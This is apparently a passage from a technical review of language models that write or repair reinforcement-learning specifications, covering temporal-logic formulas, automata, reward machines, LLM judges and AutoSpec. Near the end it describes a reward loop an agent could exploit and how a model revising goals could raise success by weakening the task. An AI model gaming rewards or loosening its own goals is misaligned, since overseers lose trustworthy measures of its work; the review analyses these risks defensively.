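| Case | Fit, GPT-4 | Fit, after repair | Grade, GPT-4 | Grade, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud monitoring | 8.99 | 36.11 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Access in a critical state | 0.21 | 0.29 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
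| Home security | 1.72 | 4.97 | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| Manufacturing | 2.32 | 2.53 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| App login | 0.60 | 8.79 | 0.75 | 4.25 |

In the login case, the intended rule was that a user who logs in always stays logged in until the session expires or the user logs out. GPT-4 began its formula with "eventually", so a single moment when nobody logs in was enough to satisfy it. The solver used the demonstrations to correct this to "always".

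The scoring method favours that change, whatever the intended meaning. It adds up the score of an "always" formula over the steps of a run, but scores an "eventually" formula only at the first step where it comes true. Without discounting, a fact that holds for ten steps scores about 10 with "always" and 1 with "eventually". The second "always" in the repaired login formula makes it too strict, because a user who logs out and stays away violates it.

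The critical-state case has the opposite error. GPT-4's formula required the system to deny access and eventually send an alert, but it didn't fit all the demonstrations. The repaired formula does, because it only requires the system to eventually send an alert if it denies access. The repaired formula received a higher grade, even though it allows the system to let the user in.

In the home-security case, an open window or door should make the system check for motion until it identifies an intruder and eventually raises an alarm. The repair improved the fit but lowered the grade, because the new formula accepts a system that checks forever and never identifies anyone. With the other scoring method, the tool produced this formula:

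$$G\big((\text{window} \lor \text{door}) \to F(G\,\text{checking} \to (\text{intruder} \land F\,\text{alarm}))\big)$$

The graders gave this formula 5 out of 5, but as printed it allows a system that ignores the open window, never checks for motion and never raises an alarm. This is because the inner "if" statement is true whenever the system does not keep checking forever.

The score of 16 adequate formulas out of 17 is therefore weak evidence that the formulas are semantically correct. Gupta and colleagues knew the original formulas, so a program could have checked whether each resulting formula was equivalent to its original, or produced a run that satisfies one but not the other.

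Their demonstrations also contained no recording errors. If a fact is wrong in one recorded step, a program that must fit every run may have to weaken a correct formula. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this without a language model. Its method considers runs that differ from the recording in a few entries and recovers formulas closer to the true ones than an existing method does.

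### Automata from yes-or-no questions

In *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025), a program constructs the specification and the language model only answers questions about it. The specification is a deterministic finite automaton, which resembles a reward machine without the rewards. It reads a sequence of symbols and either accepts or rejects it.

In their main experiment, a robot moves through a grid with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles. The instructions are to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. In the motivating example, the person who wrote the instructions forgot a third rule, that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. In one of the two demonstrations, the robot slips into the water and detours to a drying tile.

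The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The program finds two of the smallest automata that fit all labelled examples so far, and a sequence on which they disagree, such as water followed by recharging.
2. It asks the language model whether this sequence is allowed. The model can reason first but must finish with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The program adds a yes or no to the labelled examples and ignores "unsure".
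3. After a fixed number of questions, at most 32, it takes the smallest automaton that fits the examples.
4. A planner works out how an agent with this automaton as its goal would behave. If the demonstrations look unlikely, the program proposes new labelled examples that would make them less surprising.

At the end, the program returns the automaton D with the lowest value of

$$U(D,\xi) = -\log \Pr(\xi \mid D) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(D)$$

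Here ξ is the demonstrated path, Pr(ξ | D) is the probability that an agent pursuing D would take it, and λ sets the penalty for a larger automaton. Suppose the detour has a probability of 0.001 without the drying rule and 0.2 with it. With natural logarithms, the first term falls from 6.9 to 1.6, so the program adds the rule if the larger automaton raises the penalty by less than 5.3.

This gives the program negative examples drawn from good runs, which Janaka lacks. If the robot could have recharged sooner by skipping the drying tile, its detour suggests that the shorter route was forbidden. The inference requires a description of how the environment behaves and an expert that takes no pointless detours. An expert that drops its key out of habit could lead the program to infer that dropping the key is compulsory. The model could not correct a label the program had already assigned, because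 the program checks its list of examples before querying the model.

By the same reasoning, an action's absence from the demonstrations is evidence for masking it only if the expert would otherwise have had a reason to take it. An efficient expert in LockedRoom never drops the key, whether or not the rules allow it, so its runs give no evidence about whether to mask "drop". If the expert walks around lava when the direct route is shorter, that is evidence for a mask that blocks stepping into lava.

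### What the questions and the demonstrations contributed

The grid experiment used Mixtral-8x7B as the language model. When the program asked the model no questions, it ran out of iterations before finding an automaton that scored as well as the true one. Results improved with more questions, and many runs found exactly the true automaton. Other runs found automata that were almost indistinguishable from the true one in that grid but might behave differently in another.

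The demonstrations were still necessary when the prompt contained all three rules, since finding a good automaton took 5 to 15 rounds. When the prompt omitted the drying rule, the demonstrations largely made up for it. This worked less well in a version based on Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which makes many queries that matter little to the result, so wrong answers do more harm. These results come from one task with two demonstrations.

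In a separate test without demonstrations, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo about seven simple rules for sequences of zeros and ones, such as "never three zeros in a row". The share of wrong answers ranged from 3% to 100%, with a median of 33%. For two of the rules, all 30 answers were wrong. Random guessing would get about half right, so these errors probably came from a misread rule or a reversed label.

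They write that the "unsure" option reduced the error rate by up to 10%, but the rate fell only because the total number of answers grew. Their tables list the same number of wrong answers with and without the option, and the "unsure" answers are added to the original 30. The grid experiment is better evidence for the option, which clearly improved the automata there.

Current models would make far fewer mistakes on such questions, but even a better model would lack any rule it had not been given, and the demonstrations supplied such rules.

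Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also let models write a program to answer the questions, but this never led to an adequate automaton. They describe two such programs, neither of which implements the rule behind the examples. One, written by GPT-4o from a prompt without the drying rule, checks only that the sequence contains a recharging tile and no lava, so it accepts water followed by recharging, although the prompt listed that exact sequence as a negative example inferred from the demonstrations. The other copies the listed examples into its code and returns "unsure" for most other sequences that avoid lava and include recharging.

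### Preconditions and feature masks

A precondition states what must be true before an action can work, so it can serve directly as a rule in an action mask. In *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), a language model receives the state before and after an action and infers the action's preconditions and effects. When a precondition fails in a new setting, the model proposes a change to the plan so that the precondition holds.

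Many facts are true before any action, so it is difficult to tell which ones are preconditions. When the expert in LockedRoom toggles the yellow door, it is next to the door, the door is closed and its hands are empty. If the model took empty hands as a precondition, the mask would block "toggle" for an agent holding the key, so the agent could never open the green door. A recording of the expert opening the green door would refute this precondition. But a successful recording can't reveal a precondition that the model has left out, because the expert never tries an action that fails.

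Failed attempts can reveal an action's preconditions. In *Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback*, Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo guess the preconditions and effects of actions in seven planning domains. It found 41% to 70% of them from the descriptions alone, and all of them after the system had tried out actions and read the error messages, which named an unmet precondition. This measure does not count superfluous preconditions, which would block valid actions. There can't have been serious ones, though, since a planner using the results solved all 20 tasks in every domain.

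*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) tested how demonstrations change masks that a language model writes, although these masks select state features instead of actions. A robot arm hands over a mug, and the mask marks which of 19 numbers, such as the position of the laptop, matter to the user's request. If the user says only "stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infers what the user wants the robot to avoid. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76% of the time.

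GPT-4o then wrote the masks, with these results:

| Instruction | Share of selected features that matter | Share of features that matter that were selected |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified from the demonstration | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The clarified masks let through far fewer irrelevant features. They may also have hidden slightly more relevant ones, but the difference between 0.91 and 0.88 is about the size of the measurement error.

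Hwang and colleagues also compared two ways of using the masks to learn what the user wants. A hard mask sets every unselected feature to zero. Their softer method keeps all the features but penalises the learned reward for depending on unselected ones. With perfect masks, both methods beat a standard method without a mask. With the language model's masks, the soft method still beat the standard one, but the hard mask did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. When the model wrongly excludes a feature, the soft method lets the demonstrations outweigh the mistake, while a hard mask hides the feature however many demonstrations there are. A draft action mask taken from an expert's runs would probably also work better as a soft penalty.

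## ARM-FM: reward machines written from a task description

Many tasks have a written description but no recordings of an expert. *ARM-FM* (Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) turns such a description into a reward machine, an automaton that tracks an agent's progress and rewards it along the way. GPT-4o receives the description and a picture of the environment and writes the automaton, along with a Python labelling function for each event that can change the automaton's state and a plain English instruction for each state. An embedding model converts each instruction into a list of numbers, which the agent's network reads together with its observation. Similar instructions get similar numbers, so what the agent learns about picking up a blue key also helps it pick up a red one.

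ARM-FM has no action masks, so the agent can always take any action. A faulty reward machine therefore cannot put the goal out of reach, as a mask that wrongly blocks an action can, but it can still reward the agent for the wrong thing.

### The machine for UnlockToUnlock

In the grid task UnlockToUnlock, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door, fetch a second key from the room behind it, open another door and pick up a ball in the goal room. GPT-4o's machine has six states:

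| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | Agent has the yellow key | u1 | 0.1 |
| u1 | Yellow door is open | u2 | 0.2 |
| u1 | Agent does not have the yellow key | u0 | −0.1 |
| u2 | Agent has the red key | u3 | 0.1 |
| u3 | Red door is open | u4 | 0.2 |
| u3 | Agent does not have the red key | u2 | −0.1 |
| u4 | Agent is in the goal room | u5 | 0.3 |
| u4 | Agent has the ball | u5 | 1 |

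If none of a state's events occurs, the machine stays where it is.

Most of the labelling functions are simple. The one for the yellow door searches the grid for a yellow door whose "open" flag is true. The one for the goal room only checks whether the agent's column is below 5, which a code comment describes as an "example check". This works if the goal room is at the left edge of the grid, but in a mirrored layout the machine would never register that the agent had entered it.

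The agent probably never receives the reward of 1 for picking up the ball. It has to enter the goal room before it can pick up the ball, and when it enters, the machine moves to u5 and gives a reward of 0.3. Training still works because the agent also receives the environment's own reward for completing the task.

### One training step

For the MiniGrid tasks, Castanyer and colleagues used DQN, which trains a network to estimate Q for each action. Suppose the agent is at the yellow door with the yellow key, so the machine is in u1.

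1. The network reads the grid and the embedding of u1's instruction and estimates Q for every action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate or, with probability ε, a random one. Here it toggles the door.
2. The environment opens the door and returns a reward of 0.
3. The labelling functions examine the new grid. The one for the yellow door returns "true", so the machine moves to u2 and adds a reward of 0.2.
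4. The program stores the old and new grids, the old and new machine states, the action and the total reward.
5. Every fourth step, it draws 32 stored steps and shifts the network's estimates towards the total reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next step.

If the best estimate in u2 is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the target for "toggle" is 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.695. Without the machine, the agent would not get the reward of 0.2, and the estimate for u2 would stay near zero until the agent found the ball by chance.

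### Results with three seeds

Castanyer and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and plotted most of the results as curves. On Door Key grids of several sizes, with fixed and random layouts, their agent earned more reward than ordinary DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself. On three long tasks, UnlockToUnlock, BlockedUnlockPickup and KeyCorridor, it earned nearly the full reward, while the other methods made no progress.

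In Craftium, a three-dimensional world resembling Minecraft, the agent had to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, and the environment rewarded only the diamond. PPO agents consistently completed the sequence within ten million steps with the reward machine's rewards, but made minimal progress without them. The reward machine raised the success rate on most of five robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, although placing an object on a shelf required careful tuning of the learning algorithm.

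These comparisons show that GPT-4o can write reward machines good enough to make some very hard tasks learnable. But none of them includes a machine written by a person, and the gain over training without intermediate rewards is weak evidence of how GPT-4o's machines compare with a programmer's.

The instructions matter most when one agent learns several tasks. In XLand-MiniGrid, where a program generates tasks from a list of goals and rules, agents with both the rewards and the embeddings kept a high success rate on ten tasks at once. Agents with only the rewards did worse because they could not tell which subtask was active, and agents with only the embeddings degraded quickly. Castanyer and colleagues also trained an agent on two tasks and gave it the reward machine for a third, which combined familiar subtasks in a new way. The agent solved the third task without further training. This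 tested only one combination, so it doesn't show how often such transfer works.

### What the critic let through

A second language model, the critic, reviews GPT-4o's first draft using a checklist. It looks for missing cases, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit, and either answers "no changes needed" or lists changes. After several rounds, the labelling functions go through the same process. A person can replace the critic in any round.

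People corrected the reward machines in three of the seven environments or groups of environments that Castanyer and colleagues list. One machine had no transition for an agent that drops its key, although the critic's checklist includes missing edge cases. KeyCorridor's machine gave rewards too rarely, so a person suggested rewarding the agent for going through doors. In Meta-World, the rewards led agents to grasp the object and then leave it where it was, so a person rescaled them.

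Some errors remain in the published machines. The code for KeyCorridor contains a function that its machine never uses, and the code for UnlockToUnlock contains the comment about the example check. Both errors are harmless, but they break the checklist's rules, so the critic did not reliably enforce even the simplest ones.

The faults in the machine for the diamond task are more serious. It declares four states but uses a fifth, and it attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to nonexistent transitions out of the starting state. As written, it rewards only wood. The agents learned the whole sequence, so the code they trained with probably had the rewards in the right places. Still, no person had corrected this machine, and a short program could have detected both faults.

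### A language model as judge

Castanyer and colleagues also had open models of various sizes write machines, code and instructions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether the results were correct. Larger models such as Qwen3-32B did much better than small ones, and Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than at writing labelling code. No person corrected the machines, and Qwen3-30B judged them by reading them, without running them.

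A judge that only reads the code can miss errors that depend on the environment. The check for a column number below 5 looks reasonable under the name "entered goal room", but a judge cannot verify it without the map. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, especially if both belong to the same family, as Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-32B do.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) measured such errors for formal specifications of programming problems. GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 of its own specifications, which the researchers also evaluated on concrete test cases:

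| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test cases | 310 | 26 |
| Failed at least one test case | 49 | 142 |

The judge accepted about a quarter of the faulty specifications, but it also rejected some correct ones, so its overall acceptance rate of 68% was close to the 64% that passed the tests. A judge of this quality can therefore show that large models write better machines than small ones, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to train an agent with a particular machine.

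ARM-FM's judge may be less accurate. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models judged about 2,700 Java and Python functions. The best, GPT-4-turbo, often misjudged whether code was correct, and models with tens of billions of parameters could not handle the task. Qwen3-30B is that size, though newer. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that judges may also reject correct code because they infer requirements that nobody stated.

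Running the machine gives independent evidence. *CEDAR* (2026) has a language model judge individual sequences of events, then executes the resulting automaton and uses any inconsistencies as counterexamples. The test could be simpler for XLand-MiniGrid, because each task has an exact goal that a program can evaluate, such as "the agent holds the blue key". One could check over many episodes that the machine reaches its final state when the goal is true and not before.

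### Do the rewards change the best policy?

An agent that maximises the machine's rewards might not be doing the original task as well as possible. Castanyer and colleagues state a proposition that rules this out under two conditions:

- No loop through the machine's states has a positive total reward.
- The reward for reaching the final state is larger than everything the agent can collect without reaching it.

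ARM-FM states that the proposition holds for the machines in its experiments, but the published machines often don't meet the proposition's conditions. The Craftium row in the following table is filled in as if the misplaced rewards were on the transitions they were evidently meant for.

| Machine | Highest loop total | Most collected before the end, without loops | Final reward | Meets both conditions |
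|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | Yes |
| UnlockToUnlock | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 (on entering the room) | No |
| KeyCorridor | No loops | 0.55 | 0.5 | No |
| Craftium | No loops | 1.5 | 1.25 | No |
| Meta-World | +0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | No |

A final reward that is too small may do no harm. In KeyCorridor, the agent keeps the 0.55 it has already collected if it opens the last door, and it cannot collect that amount twice, so it gains nothing by stopping before the door.

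The loop in the Meta-World machine is more worrying. The robot earns 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, and loses 0.4 for letting go. Letting go returns the machine to its starting state, where the robot can earn the same rewards again. Each round gains 0.2, so fifteen rounds earn 3.0, more than the 2.9 for doing the whole task once. Whether the robot would earn more by looping in practice depends on how long an episode lasts, how quickly it can repeat the grasp and how large the environment's own reward is. A penalty of 0.6 for letting go would remove the problem. A person had already adjusted this machine's rewards, but a program that adds up the rewards around every loop would still have found the problem.

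The two conditions together are still not enough when the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.5 for a key and 1 for the goal, with γ = 0.99. On one route, the agent gets the key at step 19 and reaches the goal at step 20. On another, it gets the key at step 5 and reaches the goal at step 21. The machine's discounted rewards total 1.23 on the first route and 1.29 on the second, so the agent prefers the second, although the first is better under the original task because it is faster. The agent loses only one step, but even that contradicts the proposition.

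Potential-based shaping avoids this. It assigns each state a score Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Over a run, these additions cancel except at the two ends, so they cannot make one route better than another. ARM-FM's rewards look similar but omit the small penalty of (1 − γ)Φ for each step the agent spends in the same state. That penalty would offset the advantage of collecting the key early.

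### Labels from a vision model

ARM-FM's labelling functions read the simulator's internal state, which a robot with only a camera does not have. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use a model that handles both images and text to decide which facts hold in each picture. Because its answers are often wrong, the program does not commit to one machine state. It keeps a probability for each state, called the belief, and updates it after every picture:

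$$b_t(u') \propto \sum_{u} b_{t-1}(u) \sum_{L} P(L \mid u)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(u,L)=u']\,P(\tilde L \mid L)$$

Here $\tilde L$ is the set of facts the vision model reports, and L is a set of facts that might be true. P(L | u) is the probability of L when the machine is in state u, and the bracketed term is 1 if L moves the machine from u to u′ and 0 otherwise. $P(\tilde L \mid L)$ comes from each fact's measured true-positive rate, which is how often the model reports the fact when it holds, and its false-positive rate, which is how often the model reports it when it does not.

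In Parac and Ardon's example, the agent has to reach a red object on a grid of 64 squares. Six squares contain an object, two of them red, and every object is either a circle or a triangle. The true-positive rate is 0.9 and the false-positive rate 0.05. Suppose the vision model reports "red" but no shape. There are two likely explanations:

- The square is empty and "red" is a false positive: 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.0369.
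- The object is red and the model missed its shape: 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.0024.

The probability that the agent has reached a red object is therefore 0.0024 / 0.0393, or about 0.06. If the model outputs both "red" and "circle", the probability is 0.84. The agent's reward is the change in the expected total, so if the machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching a red object, the agent receives about 0.06 in the first case and 0.84 in the second.

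On this grid, the vision model's labels were 99.6% accurate and the belief made no difference. The belief did matter in a simulated robot scene with a drawer, a window, their locks and a cube. The table gives success rates averaged over five seeds. "Simple belief" tracks probabilities without information about which facts are plausible in each state.

| Task | Labels taken as true | Simple belief | Full belief | Correct labels |
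|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The gain came from knowledge about the scene, such as the fact that a locked drawer must be unlocked before it can open. Tracking probabilities alone did not help. The comparison also favours the full belief, because only its machines had extra states for unlocking.

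The weakest label was "the window is fully open", which was right in 59% of frames. The window was fully open in 36% of them, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 64% of the time. Only the task of closing and locking both the drawer and the window depended on recognising when they were closed. A different learning algorithm raised the success rate on that task from 0.53 to 0.92 with the same labels, so bad labels were only part of the difficulty.

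Parac and Ardon made a cleaner comparison on the grid, where all methods used the same machine. They flipped each correct label with a probability of 2%. In a task that required visiting six objects in a set colour order, these errors put a machine that took labels as true into the wrong state in 46% of episodes. Success was 0.55 with labels taken as true, zero with the simple belief and 0.79 with the full belief. The assumed error rate matters, though it need not be exact. At a true flip rate of 5%, assuming half that rate did no harm, but assuming double reduced success from 0.52 to zero.

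People wrote the machines and symbols for all these training runs. In a separate test, the language model Gemma 4 wrote its own symbols and then 120 machines for 12 tasks. The test compared each machine with an expert's on sequences of up to 15 labels, which is much stronger evidence than a judge's opinion. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to the expert's and six were malformed, for example because they had two possible next states. The prompts contained detailed rules about each environment and asked for a separate machine for each independent subtask. When Gemma had to write a single machine for the whole task, it failed every time on three of the four robot tasks, even with the experts' symbols.

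### When the machine itself comes from noisy labels

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) learn the reward machine from the agent's own runs, without a language model. In one of their tasks, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office. Two of the 108 squares have coffee, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. Because the other 106 squares have no coffee, false alarms are still about half as common as correct detections, so a detection means only a 65% chance of coffee.

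If the agent stays on that square and the sensor reports coffee twice more, the belief that it has coffee rises to 88% and then 96%. But if the readings all have the same cause, the repeats add no information. Errors in generated labelling code repeat like this. A wrong column number gives the same wrong answer every time the agent stands on the same square, so counting each answer as new evidence increases confidence in the error.

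To learn a reward machine, the program samples ten possible event sequences from each episode, using the sensor probabilities. A logic-learning system then searches for a small machine that explains most of them. The machine may leave unlikely sequences unexplained, since an exact fit would reproduce the sensor's mistakes. The program learns a new machine when the current one disagrees too often with the known outcomes of episodes. This requires a reliable signal of whether the agent succeeded, even though the event labels are unreliable.

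With one or two noisy sensors, the learned machines generally performed about as well as handwritten ones, though training took longer. An older method that trusts every label did well on most tasks without noise, but much worse with it. On the hardest office task, visiting four places in order, one of the five sets of maps caused trouble when a detection was right only 80% of the time. At the same noise level, performance dropped sharply for sequences of five places, because few runs were free of errors.

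When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. In the handwritten machine, small probabilities of false detections added up until the program ended the episode too early. They added up more slowly in the learned machine. So the machine that describes the task correctly is not always the best one to train with when labels are unreliable.

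The learned machine can also leave out a necessary step. If the only route to the office passes the coffee, a machine that rewards just reaching the office fits every successful run, so the program omits the coffee step. The omission has no effect until the agent can reach the office by another route.

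## LARL-RM and SCALAR: drafts corrected by the agent's experience

Castanyer and colleagues revise ARM-FM's reward machines only before training. The agent's runs can also be used to correct a draft, since they show which events earn a reward and what each action uses up. LARL-RM revises an automaton when the agent earns a reward that the automaton ruled out. SCALAR revises the written preconditions of skills in a survival game.

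### LARL-RM: a draft that narrows the search

In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that has to infer the reward machine for its task from the rewards it receives. GPT-3.5 Turbo narrows the search by writing a finite automaton that accepts the event sequences which could earn a reward. An earlier method relied on a human expert for this advice.

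In the test task, a car drives on a small road map. GPT is prompted to act as an expert in American traffic rules and explain how to turn right at an intersection. In response to further prompts, it matches the steps to the simulation's symbols, such as "green light" and "pedestrian", and arranges them into states and transitions.

A draft is compatible with the true reward machine if it accepts every sequence that ends in a positive reward, even if it also accepts sequences that earn nothing. A draft that accepts everything is therefore compatible but unhelpful. An incompatible draft resembles a mask with a false block, because it rejects at least one sequence that ends in a positive reward.

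### When a run contradicts the draft

In one case study, the car may take any route to its destination, b, and earns the reward if the light there is green and no car or pedestrian is in the way. GPT's draft also required the car to pass intersection J first. The correction works like this:

1. A solver looks for the smallest reward machine that fits all stored runs and pays only for sequences the draft accepts. It tries machines with one state, then two, and so on.
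2. The agent trains with this machine, taking a random action with probability ε.
3. The car reaches b by a road that bypasses J and earns a reward. The current machine predicted none, so the program stores the run.
4. The draft rejects this run, so the program adds the run to the prompt, and GPT writes a new draft without J.
5. The solver infers a new machine, and the agent starts its Q estimates again from scratch.

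LARL-RM can ask GPT for only a fixed number of new drafts. After that, it ignores any draft that contradicts a stored run. The printed pseudocode omits this rule, although the paper's text and proof rely on it. Without the rule, the solver would search forever, because no reward machine can fit a run and also obey a draft that rules the run out.

Only a rewarded run can refute a draft, so LARL-RM keeps a draft that is too permissive. This does little harm, because the reward machine must also fit the runs that earned no reward. The environment's rewards are the final standard, so if the simulation rewarded the car for running a red light, LARL-RM would learn to run red lights.

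### What the convergence theorem promises

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove that, as the number of episodes grows without limit, LARL-RM learns an optimal policy with probability 1. Each episode must be allowed to last at least m steps:

$$m = \max\{\,2|M|(|A|+1)\,n_{\max},\ |M|(|A|+1)^2\,\}$$

Here |M| is the number of environment states, |A| the number of states in the true reward machine and $n_{\max}$ the number of states in the largest draft. With 100 environment states and four states in both the machine and the draft, m is 4,000. Episodes have to be this long so that any remaining error can show up within one of them. In this example, 40 steps are enough if every sequence of events is possible in the environment. Otherwise, the learned machine is guaranteed to match the true one only on sequences that can occur.

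The proof treats the language model as an adversary, so the theorem holds however bad the drafts are but does not guarantee that a draft speeds up learning.

The theorem depends on a lemma from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), which shows that the agent eventually tries every run the environment allows. This holds because the agent takes each of the n available actions with probability at least ε/n at every step. Trying every run can take extremely long, however. With ε = 0.1 and five actions, the guaranteed minimum is 0.02 per step, so a run of ten steps that all go against the agent's current preferences has a probability of 0.02^10, or about 1 in 10^17.

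### The traffic experiments

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that LARL-RM sped up convergence by 30% in two case studies, with five runs per condition. Compatible drafts helped, and so did incompatible ones when GPT could revise them. If the program kept an incompatible draft without revising it, learning could take longer than with no draft.

This supports revising drafts during training, but the tasks were very small, and the error in the example was one unnecessary waypoint. The language model may also matter less than the inference of the reward machine. On a similar traffic task, Xu and colleagues' agent found optimal policies within 100,000 steps without a draft, while two standard methods earned almost no reward in up to two million steps.

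### SCALAR: a precondition from draft to correction

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to much longer tasks in Craftax and Craftax-Classic. GPT-5 reads a tutorial for the game and lists skills, each with its preconditions, what it gains and the resources it uses up. It also writes code that rewards each skill and detects when it is complete. A planner arranges the skills in order, and PPO trains them one at a time.

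GPT-5's draft for making an iron pickaxe required three pieces of iron, as in Minecraft. Craftax-Classic requires one. The correction went through these steps:

1. The planner made the agent collect three pieces of iron before it could try to make the pickaxe. Only 3% of stone tiles contain iron, so this took up much of the training time.
2. Some attempts succeeded, and the program collected ten successful runs. Each record lists how often the agent took each action and every change to its inventory.
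3. The records showed that making the pickaxe used up only one piece of iron.
4. GPT-5 compared the records with its draft and lowered the requirement to one.
5. The program discarded the partly trained policy and trained the skill again.

Three such revisions corrected the amounts of wood, stone and iron for the diamond task. The agent had been collecting 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before looking for a diamond, but it needed only 9, 5 and 1.

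### When the draft asks for too little

A requirement that is too low is harder to detect. Suppose the pickaxe needs two pieces of iron and the draft lists one. The agent starts with one piece and most attempts fail, but occasionally it finds more iron nearby, mines it and succeeds. A record of only the start and end of such a run would make one piece look sufficient. SCALAR therefore also gives GPT-5 the changes in between.

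Zabounidis and colleagues tested this by changing the game's recipes after GPT-5 had written the skills. The table shows how often the agent collected a diamond. PPO, in the left column, learns without written skills.

| Changed recipe | PPO | SCALAR without revision | SCALAR with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 iron | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
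| Iron sword needs 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| Crafting table needs 3 wood | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |

The crafting table comes early in the chain, so an error there ruins every later step, and the agent did far worse with that uncorrected specification than with none. Revision recovered most of the loss every time, but all these errors were in amounts. Zabounidis and colleagues leave open whether revision could also correct a draft with the wrong structure, such as one that leads the agent to the wrong kind of tool.

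### Results and ablations

The next table gives success rates after a billion training steps, averaged over five seeds. With checkpointing, the program saves the game when a skill's preconditions are first met and starts most later episodes from that save.

| Goal | Best method without written skills | SCALAR | Without checkpointing | Without checkpointing or revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a grown plant | 55.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 0.0% |
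| Collect a diamond | 46.9% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.3% |
| Enter the dungeon | 96.5% | 58.4% | 58.9% | 22.9% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 0.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Revision added about 21 points on the diamond task. Zabounidis and colleagues also credit it with the entire rise from 0% to 9% in the Gnomish Mines, but the version that scored 0% lacked checkpointing as well as revision. Without checkpointing, revision raised the rate only from 0% to 1.3%.

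The largest effect was on eating a plant. A plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the agent has to eat, drink and sleep in the meantime, which the tutorial does not mention. Zabounidis and colleagues write that successful runs revealed this. But when fewer than 2% of runs succeed, GPT-5 receives failed runs with a different prompt, which includes advice on what to do if the agent dies of hunger or thirst, so part of this correction may have come from the people who wrote the prompt.

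SCALAR did worse than the other methods at entering the dungeon. An agent can get there without fighting, so the successful runs never showed that combat was necessary. The other agents earned rewards for every achievement, learned to fight and survived more often. A successful run shows what was enough that time, which may be less than the agent needs to succeed reliably.

The revision prompt also leaves some errors in place. Under its instructions, GPT-5 must correct an amount that a run disproves, but keep a tool on the list unless a run proves that the agent can do without it. Suppose the draft wrongly lists a sword as a requirement for mining iron. The planner has the agent make a sword before every attempt, so the agent never mines iron without one, and the requirement stays. An overestimate of the iron needed is easier to notice because the surplus is still in the inventory afterwards.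 Leaving out one tool at a time in a few training episodes would reveal which tools are unnecessary.

### AutoSpec: rewriting in one direction only

GPT-5 can make SCALAR's preconditions stricter or looser. Letting a language model change a goal specification as freely would be dangerous, because the easiest way to raise an agent's success rate is to make the task easier. For example, if an agent must reach a goal without entering lava and usually fails, deleting the lava rule would raise its success rate.

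Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, prevent this in AutoSpec, which uses no language model. AutoSpec may replace a specification φ with a new one, φ′, only if every run ζ that satisfies φ′ also satisfies φ:

$$(\zeta \models \phi') \Rightarrow (\zeta \models \phi)$$

AutoSpec represents a task as a graph of regions. Each edge requires the agent to get from one region to another without leaving a safe area. If the agent does poorly on an edge, AutoSpec tries up to four changes:

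- It shrinks the target to the part that the agent has reached, and removes places where runs failed from the safe area.
- It adds a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs.
- It restricts the starting region to the part from which runs succeeded.
- It adds a detour through another region that already leads to the target.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that all four preserve the implication. For example, the detour must stay inside the original edge's safe area, so an agent that takes it still completes the original edge. In a task where part of the goal region was a trap, shrinking the target raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In randomly generated maps with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to between 50% and 60%.

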